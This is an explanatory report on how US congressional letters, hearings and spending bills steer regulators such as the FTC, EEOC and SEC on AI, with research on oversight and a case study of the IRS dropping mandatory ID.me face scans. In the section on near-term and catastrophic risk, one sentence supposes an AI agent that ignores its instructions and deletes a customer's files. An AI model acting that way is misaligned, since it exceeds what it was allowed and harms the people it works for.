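# How Legislative Letters, Hearings and Spending Bills Set Regulators' Priorities on AI

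## The tools legislators use and the agencies they press

Legislative oversight is elected legislators' review of how government agencies use the powers and money the law gives them. In the United States, members of Congress also use it to steer agencies by writing to them, questioning their leaders in public, and attaching conditions to their budgets. This steering matters especially for artificial intelligence (AI) because Congress has passed few laws on the subject. A regulator's staff may hear in the same month about a hiring program that rejects older applicants, a chatbot that encouraged a child to self-harm, and a model that could help someone attack a power grid. They cannot pursue everything, and the statutes they enforce do not rank such harms, so pressure from Congress can influence which ones they pursue.

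*Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, identifies 94 current requirements in five AI-related laws, six executive orders and three guidance documents. All 94 are duties on federal bodies. The count covers only government-wide requirements, so it does not measure how much law binds companies, but none of the five laws regulates how private firms build or sell AI systems. Congress used them to fund chip factories, coordinate research, train federal purchasing staff and promote the government's own use of AI. The TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025, which is not on GAO's list, is an exception because it requires online platforms to remove intimate images, including AI-made ones, posted without the consent of the person shown.

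Because few laws deal specifically with AI, how it is regulated depends largely on agency priorities, meaning the problems to which a regulator devotes staff, investigations, guidance and rules. These priorities can differ a good deal from what officials say matters, since an agency head can give speeches about AI without opening a case.

### What each tool can compel

Some of Congress's tools have legal force, while others work only by persuasion. Lawyers make this distinction in *Congress's Authority to Influence and Control Executive Branch Agencies* (2018), a report from the Congressional Research Service, which advises members of Congress and their staff.

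An oversight letter is a written demand or question from one or more legislators to an agency or a company, usually with a deadline. Any member can send one, but it creates no legal duty to reply, so it works by persuasion. Many letters are little more than press releases, according to the Benton Institute's *How lawmakers use letters to get their way*, a digest of reporting on the practice. But a well-targeted letter can convince an agency that it has political cover to bring a contested case, read its statute more broadly, or revive a power it had abandoned. Letters cannot give an agency new legal powers or a bigger budget, and they achieve little with officials who have no interest in the legislator's view.

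An oversight hearing is a committee session at which officials, company leaders or affected people testify about a problem or an agency's conduct. The committee's chair chooses the subject and the witnesses. Witnesses often speak under oath, and a false statement to a committee can be a crime. Invited witnesses can decline unless the committee issues a subpoena, a legal order to testify or hand over documents. A subpoena must have a legislative purpose, but the Supreme Court has interpreted that requirement broadly, and courts seldom question a committee's reasons for issuing one.

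Subpoenas are harder to enforce against the government, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Oversight Manual* (2026). Either chamber can refer a defiant witness for criminal prosecution, but the executive branch decides whether to prosecute and may be reluctant to prosecute its own officials. The alternative is a civil lawsuit. Committees therefore rely on Congress's other powers over an agency, such as control of its funding and, in the Senate, confirmation of its leaders.

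Not every legislator can use these powers. The party with more seats in a chamber chairs its committees. In the House of Representatives, most chairs can issue a subpoena alone, usually after notifying or consulting the ranking member, who leads the other party on the committee. In the Senate, only the Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee and its investigations subcommittee let a chair do so without the ranking member's consent. Members of the minority party can question witnesses, ask GAO or an agency's inspector general to investigate, and publish reports by their own staff, but they cannot convene an official hearing or compel anyone to answer. When an agency's leaders decide how fully to answer a minority letter, which only members of that party sign, they know the signers cannot issue a subpoena.

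Congress has its strongest control over agencies through spending bills. A limitation rider is a clause in a spending bill that forbids an agency to use money for a named purpose. The wording hardly varies. In the spending law for fiscal year 2022, for instance, Congress provided that "none of the funds" in one division could pay for first-class travel by agency employees in breach of federal travel rules. Once the president signs the bill, the rider is law. An agency may then still have the authority to write a rule but no lawful way to pay people to write it. Most riders lapse with the year's funding unless Congress renews them, which it often does. A rider can only stop an agency from acting, so legislators who want an agency to start something need a different tool.

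Legislators often instruct agencies through report language, the text in the committee report or explanatory statement that accompanies a spending bill. For fiscal year 2019, House and Senate negotiators urged the Environmental Protection Agency and three other bodies to cut their printing costs, and directed each to report within 90 days on its progress and expected savings. Most such instructions are not law, but agencies usually follow them because the legislators who wrote them will decide next year's budget. An agency that ignores them may lose funds or the flexibility to move money around.

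### Six agencies and their older laws

The agencies that legislators press most on AI work largely under statutes that Congress passed before anyone sold an AI product. A table lists what each agency can do.

| Agency | Main legal basis | What it can do about AI |
|---|---|---|
| Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | Federal Trade Commission Act of 1914 | Act against unfair or deceptive business practices, including false claims about an AI product; order companies to supply information for a 6(b) study, without accusing them of breaking the law |
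| Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) | Civil Rights Act of 1964 and later laws on job discrimination | Investigate and sue private employers whose hiring software discriminates |
| National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) | Vehicle safety law of 1966 | Set vehicle safety standards, investigate defects in driving software and order recalls |
| Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) | Medicare and Medicaid laws of 1965 | Set conditions for insurers and hospitals in the two public health programmes, including for insurers' use of algorithms in coverage decisions |
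| Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) | Securities laws of the 1930s and 1940 | Pursue false statements to investors about AI; supervise brokers and investment advisers who use it |
| National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) | Founding act of 1901 and later laws | Write voluntary standards and test AI models; it has no power to regulate companies |

In April 2023 the FTC, the EEOC, the Justice Department and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau jointly declared that their existing powers covered automated systems. Lina Khan, then the FTC's chair, added that there was "no AI exemption to the laws on the books". It was less clear how far those powers stretched. In *Taking Further Agency Action on AI*, a 2024 survey by two policy groups that favour regulation, Dobbs-Allsopp, Shaw and colleagues noted that the White House budget office had asked agencies in 2020 to list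 the statutes they could apply to AI, and that only the Department of Health and Human Services appeared to have answered in detail. To help fill the gap, they made more than 80 recommendations of their own, and they warned that the Supreme Court might soon make agencies' readings of old statutes easier to attack. The Court did so that June in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, which ended the doctrine that judges should defer to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law. A regulator who extends a 1914 or 1964 statute to AI at a senator's urging now runs a greater risk of losing in court.

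Old statutes also affect which complaints an agency can act on. The FTC can pursue deception, the EEOC discrimination and NHTSA a defect, whether or not software is the cause. None of the six has a general power to halt the release of an AI model because it might help someone build a weapon.

### Police patrols and fire alarms

Legislators have to learn of a problem before they can press anyone about it. The best-known account of how they do so, *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* by the political scientists McCubbins and Schwartz (1984), distinguishes two kinds of oversight. In police-patrol oversight, legislators inspect a sample of agency activity on their own initiative to find departures from what Congress wanted, and their visible scrutiny discourages such departures. For example, appropriations subcommittees question agency heads about their budgets at yearly hearings. In fire-alarm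 oversight, Congress sets up procedures that let citizens and organised groups examine agency decisions, accuse an agency of straying, and seek a remedy from the agency, the courts or Congress itself. Legislators then respond to the complaints.

The response to the Veterans Health Administration scandal of 2014 followed the second pattern. CNN and the Department of Veterans Affairs' inspector general reported long waits for care and the deaths of veterans on waiting lists. Members of both parties then opened investigations and passed legislation.

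McCubbins and Schwartz argued that a legislature can do its duty by waiting for alarms, because they are more efficient than patrols. Patrols take up the time of legislators and staff, much of it spent on agencies that are doing nothing wrong. With alarms, the people who have a stake in an agency's decisions do the work of watching it. Officials may also behave better if they expect somebody to complain. Lupia and McCubbins (1994), in *Designing Bureaucratic Accountability*, added that close monitoring defeats one of the main reasons to delegate work to an agency, which is to let specialists do it while legislators do something else.

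Electoral incentives also discourage routine oversight. *Congressional Oversight* (2016), from the Washington think tank Brookings, cites the political scientist Morris Fiorina's observation that such work wins members few votes for the effort it takes. Congress has tended to respond to complaints ("fire alarms") rather than regularly monitor agencies ("police patrols").

The arrangement depends on the people who raise the alarm. Lupia and McCubbins pointed out that an informed outsider who reports to a legislator can also mislead that legislator, who therefore needs to know something about the informant's motives. *Fire Alarms and Democratic Accountability* (Cameron and Gordon, 2021) reviews later work on two further weaknesses. The economist Canice Prendergast showed that an agency's clients complain when officials wrongly refuse them something but not when officials wrongly grant it, much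 as students protest only the grades that are too low. And a group whose views are far from the legislators' own may complain so often that the legislators stop listening.

AI changes the model slightly. McCubbins and Schwartz had in mind complaints about what an agency had done, whereas complaints about AI usually concern a company and reach the agency as a charge that it has failed to act. Oversight still depends on someone complaining. A patient whose insurer cut off care after an algorithm's prediction may know that something went wrong and can tell a senator's office. A disaster that has not yet happened has no victims to complain, so someone else, perhaps a researcher or a company insider, has to raise the alarm based on a prediction.

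### Near-term harm and catastrophic risk

A near-term harm is damage that AI systems already do to identifiable people, such as discrimination, injury or wrongful denial of care. A catastrophic risk is a possible harm on a very large scale, such as a biological attack prepared with AI's help, attacks on infrastructure, or humans losing control of AI systems.

The two terms differ in both timing and size, so some problems, such as cyberattacks, fall under both. Criminals who use AI to break into a hospital's computers do damage now, and the same skills could be catastrophic if used against a national power grid. An AI agent that ignores its instructions and deletes a customer's files does a small harm now, but such behavior worries people much more in systems with greater abilities and wider access. When legislators write about either case, the letter alone may not show which concern moved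 them, so a count of letters by topic will depend on how the person counting classifies such cases.

### Four questions about cause

Suppose a newspaper reports in March that a popular hiring program rejects older applicants. Two weeks later six senators write to the EEOC, and in June the commission publishes guidance on hiring software. The senators will probably take credit, but the same sequence of events fits other explanations. EEOC staff may have been drafting the guidance since the previous autumn. The newspaper story may have prompted both the senators and the commission, which would have acted without any letter. Officials who already wanted to act may even have welcomed the letter, or quietly encouraged it, for political cover.

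Legislators also have reasons to write to agencies that do not depend on results. *Keeping tabs on the executive* (Selin and Moore, 2023) describes oversight as a series of actions that serve as both symbol and signal. According to the Congressional Research Service, one purpose of oversight is to show constituents and interest groups that a member is active. A member who wants to be seen on the winning side therefore benefits from demanding something an agency is about to do anyway.

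Four questions help to separate influence from coincidence:

1. Did the pressure come first? If the agency acted before the letter, the letter did not cause the action. A letter that came first might have, which is as far as timing goes.
2. Was the agency already moving? Draft rules, earlier speeches, budget requests and open investigations can show that it was. Pressure may still have sped the work up or changed its scope.
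3. Did the agency cite the pressure? A rule that refers to a senator's request, or an official who testifies to it, is useful evidence. But officials have reason to flatter the legislators who fund them, and sometimes reason to deny that politics moved them at all.
4. Did it act differently from agencies that legislators did not press? This comes closest to an experiment. It is also the hardest to answer, because agencies differ in their laws, leaders and budgets, and because legislators tend to press the ones most likely to respond.

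A search of published letters can also understate Congress's influence. Committees get much of what they want from agencies through staff calls and voluntary briefings, which the Congressional Research Service calls the "unseen but predominant" part of congressional investigations. And if McCubbins and Schwartz were right that officials behave better because they expect complaints, some of Congress's influence produces no letter at all.

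## Why agencies respond to legislators, and how much

Pressure from Congress is easier to trace when legislators apply it in public. In the summer of 2000 Americans learned that failed Firestone tyres had killed more than a hundred people over several years. Congress told NHTSA, the vehicle safety regulator, to build a system by mid-2002 to collect manufacturers' records of accident claims. Officials friendlier to industry took over the agency after the 2000 election, and the work stalled. In February 2002 members of a House subcommittee sharply criticised the agency's head at a hearing. Nine months later NHTSA had finished the first phase, and in 2004 it issued its first recall using the new data.

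### From threat to compliance

*Congress in the Administrative State* (Feinstein, 2018) opens with this episode and treats oversight as a short series of choices. A committee that hears of a problem can hold a hearing or do nothing. After a hearing, the agency can do what the committee wants or carry on as before. If it carries on, the committee can give up or ask Congress to punish the agency. Congress can cut the agency's budget, narrow its mission or replace its discretion with detailed instructions in a new law, and senators can hold up its nominees. In practice, agencies can also delay by promising a review or issuing something weaker than the committee asked for.

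Whether the threat works depends on whether officials believe it. A hearing takes members' and staff time, so holding one shows that they care enough to go further. But a committee can impose few punishments without the rest of its chamber. If its members' views are far from the chamber's, a hearing may prompt colleagues to write a law the committee likes less than the original problem. An agency that understands this can ignore the threat. Feinstein found that committees seem to hold back for this reason. Hearings were 10.6% more likely when a committee's views were relatively close to its chamber's than when they were relatively far from them. They were also more likely when the agency and Congress disagreed.

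The threat of a new law on AI is probably weak. According to the law firm MoFo's newsletter, *Congressional Investigations Quarterly* (2026), members introduced about 150 AI-related bills between January 2025 and the spring of 2026, and even proposals with support from both parties faced uncertain prospects. Regulators have more reason to believe a threat to their agency's budget, because Congress has to pass spending bills anyway.

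Officials may also give way for reasons unrelated to new laws or money. Some fear being embarrassed at another hearing. A short-staffed agency may also welcome a letter that contains facts from constituents or explains what Congress meant by an unclear phrase. If agencies respond mainly to threats, they would pay more attention to committee chairs than to junior members, whereas if they respond mainly to information, they would pay the most attention to whoever writes the most helpful letter.

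### Who steered the Federal Trade Commission?

The best-known argument for the power of unspoken threats concerns the FTC, the consumer protection and competition regulator. The agency pursued one industry after another during the 1970s, and at the end of the decade an angry Congress reined it in. The political economists Barry Weingast and Mark Moran argued in 1983 that the FTC had been following Congress all along, although many observers had concluded that it was out of control. In their account, the senators on its oversight subcommittee had wanted an activist FTC, until less activist senators replaced them. Weingast and Moran compared the kinds of cases the FTC brought with the overseers' voting records and found that the mix of cases changed as the senators' views did. If they were right, a lack of hearings can be a sign of control, because officials already know what the committee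 would do to them.

The political scientist Terry Moe replied in 1987 that committees cannot threaten agencies so easily. A bill to punish an agency has to pass the whole chamber. Moe wrote, in a passage that Feinstein quotes, that by then it "may bear very little resemblance" to what the subcommittee had in mind. The compromise might turn out mild, so officials have little reason to fear it. Moe also stressed the role of the president, who can step in while committees and chambers are still settling their differences.

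Clinton, Lewis and Selin note in *Influencing the Bureaucracy* that comparing an agency's output with legislators' views works only when researchers can count and compare that output. Researchers may also mistake a common cause for influence. If the public tired of regulation in the late 1970s, the Senate and the FTC might both have changed direction without either steering the other.

Some political scientists see a lack of hearings as neglect, but Weingast and Moran's side can answer that legislators are waiting for a "fire alarm", a complaint from constituents or interest groups. Both sides expect few hearings, so counting them cannot settle the disagreement. Asking whether hearings change anything when they happen is more useful.

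### What hearings change

To measure this, Feinstein compiled a list of problems from 1991 to 2012 that Congress might have taken up, including those it ignored. It contains 14,431 "infractions", his term for agency actions that drew criticism and could plausibly have led to a hearing. Most, 11,970, came from the reports of inspectors general, who audit and investigate their own departments. The rest came from GAO's annual lists of management challenges and from critical editorials in the *New York Times* and the *Wall Street Journal*. Software searched the inspectors' reports for an agency's name near one of 42 subjects, and a research assistant checked the results. The subjects ranged from poor bookkeeping to excessive leniency towards regulated companies.

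Feinstein's list covers most of what interests Congress. Of the 5,202 oversight hearings he counted, 4,801 dealt with a topic that one of his sources had raised in the previous year. He treated an infraction as having had a hearing if a committee held one on the same agency and subject within twelve months, and as recurring if a source criticised the agency again on that subject in the twelve months after that.

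Simply comparing the problems legislators raised with those they didn't would mislead, because some problems are easier to fix than others, with or without a hearing. In the tyre case, the Transportation Department's inspector general criticised NHTSA on several points in January 2002, and legislators took up two of them at the February hearing, a late data system and a late rule on tyre-pressure warnings. NHTSA soon got the data system running, but it issued a weak version of the rule, which a court struck down, and it was still working on a replacement in September 2004. No legislator asked about the lack of peer review in recall decisions, yet NHTSA introduced it anyway, which was easy in an office of eight analysts. Legislators also didn't take up the inspector general's complaint about cost overruns, and the overruns continued.

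Feinstein therefore paired each infraction that had a hearing with a similar one that had none. Both had to concern the same subject and fall in the same two-year Congress. An algorithm then made the pairs as alike as possible on nine other factors:

- how far apart the agency, the committee and the chamber were politically (three measures);
- whether the executive branch had created the agency by its own order, whether it was mainly a regulator, and whether it dealt with defence or foreign affairs;
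- how often each newspaper, and all the sources together, had criticised the agency on the point that year.

Infractions recurred 40.9% of the time without a hearing and 33.3% of the time with one, a relative reduction of 18.5%. That is about one fewer recurrence for every thirteen infractions that got a hearing. The effect was about as large when one party controlled both the presidency and the House as when control was split.

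The effect in cases per year is harder to estimate. Feinstein writes that agencies commit 656 infractions in an average year, that 239 of them recur, and that hearings prevent another 47 from recurring. He also writes that oversight changes what agencies do 89 times a year, and does not reconcile this with the figure of 47. Both look too high. By his own count, 5,202 infractions had a hearing over 22 years, or about 236 a year, and a drop of 7.6 percentage points among those would prevent only about 18 recurrences a year. The figure of 47 is closer to the number hearings would prevent if every infraction had one.

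The evidence is weaker for disputes like those over AI, where legislators often accuse a regulator of being too lenient or too harsh with companies. Feinstein reran the analysis on the most politically contested subjects, including such complaints. He estimated a 14.6% reduction, but with only 2,070 infractions the margin of error included zero. When he divided all the infractions into seven broad groups, the estimate for civil rights and liberties was the least certain.

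The data also include only problems that auditors or editorial writers had already noticed. An agency's failure to prepare for a danger nobody had yet examined could not appear in them, so the study cannot show whether hearings help with early warnings. Recurrence is also an imperfect measure, because an infraction can disappear from the data when the inspector general moves on to other subjects, and a new complaint of the same type counts as the old one returning.

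Selection may also bias the result, because in Feinstein's theory committees choose their targets partly by whether the agency will give in. Matching on political distance removes some of that effect, but a chair may also know from staff calls that an agency is ready to act, which the study does not measure. Part of the 18.5% may therefore come from committees choosing cases they expected to win. Feinstein also notes a bias in the other direction, because an agency that gives way to avoid a hearing is never counted among the successes.

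### Who writes to agencies

Hearings make up a small part of the contact between legislators and agencies. Lowande (2018), in *Who Polices the Administrative State?*, used freedom-of-information requests to obtain the correspondence logs of 16 agencies. The logs record about 50,000 contacts from individual members of Congress between 2007 and 2011, on everything from constituents' problems and grant applications to draft regulations.

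The change of president in 2009 created something close to a natural experiment. As Barack Obama's appointees replaced George W. Bush's, some agencies moved further to the left than others. Republicans did not press those agencies noticeably harder, nor did Democrats noticeably ease off, as they should have if ideology drove oversight. In a given Congress a member had about a 36% chance of contacting a given agency, and a typical increase in the political distance between them barely changed that chance. Members wrote to the agencies their committees oversaw and to those that mattered to their districts. Agencies whose programmes performed poorly also drew more contact.

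In *Who polices the administrative state?*, an article for the Congress-focused website LegBranch, Lowande contrasts this with formal investigations, which are much more partisan. The political scientists Douglas Kriner and Eric Schickler found that between 1898 and 2014 Congress spent an extra 44 days on investigations when different parties controlled the House and the presidency. Lowande guesses that publicity explains the difference, since few people hear about a routine letter and it offers no chance to perform. If so, the AI letters that reporters cover are a poor sample of what agencies receive, because members chose to publicise most of them. The logs also don't measure influence, because they record who wrote to the agency but not what it did next.

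Ideology also helps predict which members send letters for the public record. Before issuing a final rule, a federal agency usually has to publish a draft and accept and consider comments from anyone. Lowande and the political scientist Rachel Potter studied members' comments on 35 rules that the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) proposed between 2007 and 2017, and Potter describes the results in Brookings' *Member comments*. On any one rule, the average member had a 5% chance of commenting on its substance and less than a 1% chance of making a procedural request, such as asking for more time. The members most opposed to a proposal were about three percentage points more likely to write than those closest to it, a difference equal to nearly 60% of the average rate.

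Opponents also made more procedural requests, which suggests that some wanted to slow the agency down. Opponents with experienced staff commented the most. Some letters were friendly, such as a 2007 letter about ozone limits in which Senator Tom Carper wished the EPA administrator and his family a merry Christmas.

These results fit Lowande's guess about publicity, but they come from a single agency whose rules are unusually controversial. Potter adds that comments may come too late to change much, because by then an agency has put a lot of work into its draft and is reluctant to rewrite it. A member who works with officials earlier may have more influence.

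### Who gets an answer

*Why Comment?* (Kinnard 2026), a study still in progress, examines which legislators' letters the SEC, the securities regulator, takes most seriously. When the SEC issues a final rule, it cites the individual comments it considered, so a researcher can count how often it cites each legislator's comment. Members of Congress submitted 451 comments on the 183 rules in the study, all proposed between 2010 and early 2023. The main analysis covers 255 comments on the substance of rules that the SEC later finalised. The SEC cited 149 of these at least once.

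The length of a comment mattered most. The typical comment was two pages long, and Kinnard's estimates imply that doubling a comment's length raised its chance of a citation by about 12 percentage points. The SEC gave no extra attention to chairs of its oversight committees, members of the majority party or members of the president's party. Kinnard concludes that Congress has limited power to compel the SEC to listen, and that members would do better to hire more staff and write more detailed comments.

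The finding about chairs is less secure than those about length and majority members. Few chairs signed comments, and the margin of error is so wide that a chair's signature could have raised the chance of a citation by up to about 30 percentage points. Long comments also make more separate points, which gives the SEC more occasions to cite them. A citation shows that the SEC considered a comment, but not that the comment changed its decision. In 2021, for example, the SEC proposed that companies disclose their reasons for buying back their own shares. Senators Marco Rubio and Tammy Baldwin wrote in support, and the final rule cited their comment and kept the requirement, but the SEC had proposed it before they wrote.

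Even so, the results don't fit well with the view that agencies act out of fear, which implies that a chair's comment should count for more than a junior member's. Kinnard notes that a separate 2019 study by Lowande found something closer to this. Agencies gave priority to policy requests from majority members, and the more politicised an agency was, the more it favoured the president's party. The SEC may be different because a commission of several members runs it and it has more independence than most agencies.

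Both accounts could also be right for other reasons. The threat may come from Congress as a whole, which would make officials careful with every member's comment. The political scientists Pamela Ban and Hye Young You found in 2019 that comments from members of Congress were among the most likely to be cited in SEC rules. A comparison among members, like Kinnard's, cannot detect an advantage that all of them share. Effort may matter too. In Feinstein's account, a hearing worries an agency partly because it takes effort. A two-page comment takes little, so it is weak evidence of what its author will do next.

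Comments also have a legal advantage over oversight letters, because an agency must consider comments and explains its decisions at length in case a court reviews them. Many oversight letters ask for information, which takes staff time to provide and may embarrass the agency, so a well-researched demand for documents may get a slower reply than a vague one. Kinnard's advice to write longer and better comments may therefore not apply to letters about AI.

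### When many committees oversee one agency

AI touches the work of many committees. MoFo counted around ten hearings and more than 20 letters about AI in the private sector in the first three months of 2026, on subjects including Chinese AI systems, data centres, jobs and children's toys. A survey of federal executives suggests that legislators have less influence over an agency when more committees oversee it.

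Clinton and colleagues surveyed 6,690 federal executives and programme managers in 2007 and 2008, when a Democratic Congress faced a Republican president, and 2,225 of them replied, from 128 agencies and bureaus. The survey asked how much influence the White House and congressional committees had over the agency's policy, and how many committees actively oversaw the agency. The more committees executives reported, the more influence they attributed to the White House relative to the committees. Across agencies, the White House's relative influence was nearly a third of a standard deviation higher with three or four committees than with one or two. Among executives in the same agency, the difference was about a tenth of a standard deviation.

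The Department of Homeland Security is the standard example, with 108 committees and subcommittees claiming a role in overseeing it. A president can give an agency a single set of directions, whereas committees have to agree on what they want, and each may leave the hard work to the others. The researchers could not confidently separate these causes. In their data, the number of committees mattered, but the spread of the committees' political views made no detectable difference.

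The survey covers a single Congress and records what officials believed, which may differ from what happened. It also measures influence relative to the president, so it does not show that Congress is weak in absolute terms. Feinstein reaches nearly the opposite conclusion about overlapping committees and recommends more of them, because they make it more likely that at least one will be willing to hold a hearing. The two findings are compatible, since more committees can mean more hearings and still leave an agency free to choose among conflicting demands.

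### Letters from the minority

Letters from the minority party show most clearly how agencies respond without a threat, since the signers cannot compel an answer. On 13 February 2026, House Oversight Committee Democrats (2026) complained that the Department of Health and Human Services had answered only one of the more than 20 letters they sent it in 2025. Most of the 21 unanswered letters they listed concerned public health or staff cuts, but one, from March 2025, was about AI and the Department of Government Efficiency, the Trump administration's cost-cutting team.

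They also objected that a department official had cancelled a vaccine briefing for their staff in January. They say he falsely claimed that the department had for years declined to schedule briefings at the minority's request. The health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., had told senators before his confirmation that "if Congress asks me for information, you will get it immediately".

Democrats on the House Energy and Commerce Committee also reported similar trouble. In *E&C Democrats Slam Anemic Responses to Oversight Requests* (2026), they said that the department had sent one unhelpful letter in reply to ten inquiries containing 123 questions and document requests. Both accounts come from the Democrats making the complaints, but there is a precedent. Early in Trump's first term, his administration told agencies to ignore Democrats' requests, and members of both parties condemned the instruction,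 according to LegBranch. Lowande suggests that Republicans objected because they benefit when Democrats share the work of watching agencies.

Members of the majority party do not always get a reply either. MEAWW's *Republicans, Democrats accuse DHS of blocking oversight as frustration boils over* reports that some Republicans also say the Department of Homeland Security repeatedly left their requests unanswered, making it harder for them to oversee its budget and defend it in public.

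A letter can be worth sending even if the agency never answers it, because it puts a question on record. MoFo described Democrats' letters, joint reports and unofficial hearings in early 2026 as groundwork for investigations that could start quickly if the party won back the House or the Senate in the November elections. An agency that expects control of Congress to change therefore has some reason to answer the minority, whose members may soon chair the committees that oversee it.

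## Letters about the government's own use of AI

Some letters about AI concern a system the agency itself has bought, so its officials can meet the demand by changing a contract. The best-documented case began on 17 November 2021, when the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax agency, announced that people would soon need an account with a private company, ID.me, to see their tax records online. New users would photograph an identity document and take a selfie, and facial recognition software would compare the two faces. People with an old IRS username could keep using it until the summer of 2022.

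Congress had given the IRS two instructions that were hard to follow together. In 2015 it required agencies to use a single government login service, which became Login.gov. In March 2021 it told the IRS to open an online portal for advance child tax credit payments as soon as practical. By then federal standards called for a face comparison before anyone could open an account holding such sensitive records. Login.gov did not offer one, according to GAO's *Taxpayer Identity Verification* (2025), and Treasury officials told GAO that ID.me was the only certified vendor. The IRS signed an $86 million contract for ID.me's service in June 2021.

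At a House Oversight Committee hearing in May 2019, Joy Buolamwini, founder of the campaign group Algorithmic Justice League, testified that any agency considering facial recognition for access to services should make sure people had another way to prove who they were. The IRS later launched ID.me without letting users choose an alternative.

### From the first story to the reversal

The November press release attracted almost no attention. On 19 January 2022 the security news site KrebsOnSecurity (2022) published an account of a difficult attempt to sign up, and the account went viral. The *Washington Post* reported on the plan the following week.

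On Friday 28 January, the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, urged the IRS to stop its facial recognition plan in its *Letter to IRS on Facial Recognition* (2022). The same day, an official at the Treasury, the IRS's parent department, told reporters that the two agencies were looking into alternatives to ID.me. A few legislators had already objected publicly. Lawder's *U.S. Treasury weighs alternatives to ID.me after privacy concerns raised* (2022) quoted Senator Ron Wyden, the Oregon Democrat who chaired the Finance Committee, as saying he was "very disturbed", and Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, as calling the plan a "very, very bad idea".

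The main letters from Congress came the next week. On Thursday 3 February, fifteen Republican senators sent the IRS fifteen questions to answer by 27 February. The Office of Senator Mike Crapo, the senior Republican on the Finance Committee, published the text as *Republicans Raise Serious Concerns with Intrusive IRS Identity Verification Measures*. The senators asked how the IRS had chosen ID.me, who could see the data and what would happen to it if the contract ended, but they did not ask the agency to drop the company. In a second letter, Senators Jeff Merkley, a Democrat, and Roy Blunt, a Republican, wanted the IRS to stop collecting face data and to ban the practice. Roger Wicker, the senior Republican on the Commerce Committee, began a third letter by citing the *Post*, as the committee's *Wicker Questions IRS Security System Requiring Taxpayers to Submit Video Selfie* shows.

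On Friday 4 February IRS officials briefed Senate staff from both parties and, separately, staff of the House Oversight Committee, which had asked for a meeting after reading the news reports. The House Oversight Committee (2022) described its session in a letter a week later. The officials defended their choice of ID.me but said that within weeks people could use the services without submitting a photo. They disclosed that seven million Americans had signed up at the IRS's direction, that 13% of users had had trouble getting verified, and that under IRS record-keeping rules the company would keep users' face data for seven years.

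On Monday 7 February, Wyden (2022) wrote to the IRS commissioner, Charles Rettig, asking the agency to remind people that they could file taxes without a face scan and tell them how to reach other services without one. He also asked it to suspend the ID.me requirement, keep the old accounts working and let people open new ones, and to move to Login.gov in the longer term. Lieu and three other House Democrats wrote the same day to ask the agency to halt the plan and consult civil rights groups. Later that day, the IRS announced that it would "transition away" from an outside company's facial recognition. Wyden tweeted that the agency was doing so "as I requested earlier today".

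### How much the letters caused

Others also linked the result to their own efforts. The privacy campaigner Kade Crockford wrote, "Fighting back works!" (quoted in Common Dreams, 2022). In a letter to ID.me that April, the House Oversight Committee (2022) noted that the reversal had come days after a briefing for its staff.

Wyden's letter is the least likely cause. He sent it three days after officials had promised alternatives and ten days after the Treasury had said it was looking for them. The three letters of 3 February came before the promise but after the Treasury's statement, so they could have made the IRS move faster or go further but could not have started the search.

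The IRS, however, does not seem to have acted before the public outcry. Its officials could not tell the House committee's staff why they had left alternatives out of the original launch. The Treasury's statement came nine days after the first viral story, and by then legislators, campaigners and journalists were all complaining. But in *Treasury weighing alternatives to ID.me over privacy concerns*, a report carried by Accounting Today, the official who announced the search did not attribute it to worries about the software.

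The IRS did not credit any letter either. In its announcement, Rettig said only that "we understand the concerns that have been raised" (IRS, 2022). Three years later, GAO found that the IRS had put new privacy terms into its orders for ID.me as one of several steps to address concerns from Congress and other stakeholders. This is better evidence than Wyden's tweet that the letters had an effect, but it does not separate the influence of legislators from that of advocacy groups, which were asking for much the same thing.

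Nine other federal agencies and thirty states also used ID.me at the time, mostly to check people claiming benefits, and they offer a rough comparison. Reporters had written in June 2021 about unemployment claimants who waited days or weeks for the company to verify them, but nothing like the IRS's reversal followed. Congress pressed the IRS much harder in early 2022, but the IRS also deals with nearly every adult, and the story broke as the tax filing season opened. The comparison no longer works after 8 February, because ID.me announced that day a way to verify people without automated facial recognition and said that all its users could delete their selfies from 1 March.

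The press coverage was probably the main cause, since it alarmed both the public and legislators. Congress contributed a meeting at which officials had to offer something definite, and complaints from both parties that left the IRS with few defenders.

### What the IRS did next

The change was smaller than the announcement suggested. From 21 February, according to the IRS (2022), taxpayers could choose a live video interview instead of the selfie, but ID.me still ran the system and conducted the interviews. The company already used video calls for people its software failed to match, so the IRS had mainly opened that option to everyone. Officials had offered something close to this on 4 February, before Wyden sent his letter.

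The privacy terms were a more solid gain. The IRS ordered ID.me to delete face data within 24 to 48 hours of a successful or abandoned verification attempt, delete recordings of video interviews within 30 days, and prove the deletions. IRS staff inspected the deletion code at the company's offices. ID.me complained to GAO that the terms were not based on data and had weakened its defences against fraud.

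The IRS met part of Wyden's request on old accounts, keeping them working until June 2023, about a year longer than planned, but it did not reopen the old system to new users. It also promised to bring in Login.gov after the April 2022 filing deadline. Biometric Update's *GSA's Login.gov not ready for authentication volume IRS needs* reported that taxpayers still could not use it to reach their accounts nearly a year later. In March 2023 the inspector general of the General Services Administration (GSA), which runs Login.gov, found that the service did not meet the federal standard and that the GSA had misled other agencies about it. Wyden had acknowledged in his letter that Login.gov could not yet compare applicants with their official photos, and had proposed that people do the checking instead. Login.gov won certification in October 2024. In December 2025, however, the IRS removed it as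 a sign-in provider for e-Services, its system for tax professionals, according to the IRS's *IRM Procedural Update* (2025).

Meanwhile the government spent more on ID.me. By April 2025 the IRS had committed $234.7 million to it. Collins (2026) describes a new agreement under which the agency can order up to $1 billion of services by the end of 2030. According to an IRS web page from June 2026 quoted by PPC Land, taxpayers need an ID.me account to sign in and see their tax information.

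The privacy terms may not last either. In 2026 the IRS proposed letting ID.me keep face data for much longer. The company's usual limit is 36 months (Biometric Update, *IRS proposal could turn taxpayer facial verification into long-term fraud database*). In October 2026 Wyden and Senator Elizabeth Warren again criticised the IRS and the Treasury for using ID.me (Bracken 2026, *Treasury, IRS use of third-party ID verification under fire*). By then the White House budget office had directed agencies to make Login.gov the government's universal sign-on. That directive supported the senators' position, but their party no longer controlled the Senate.

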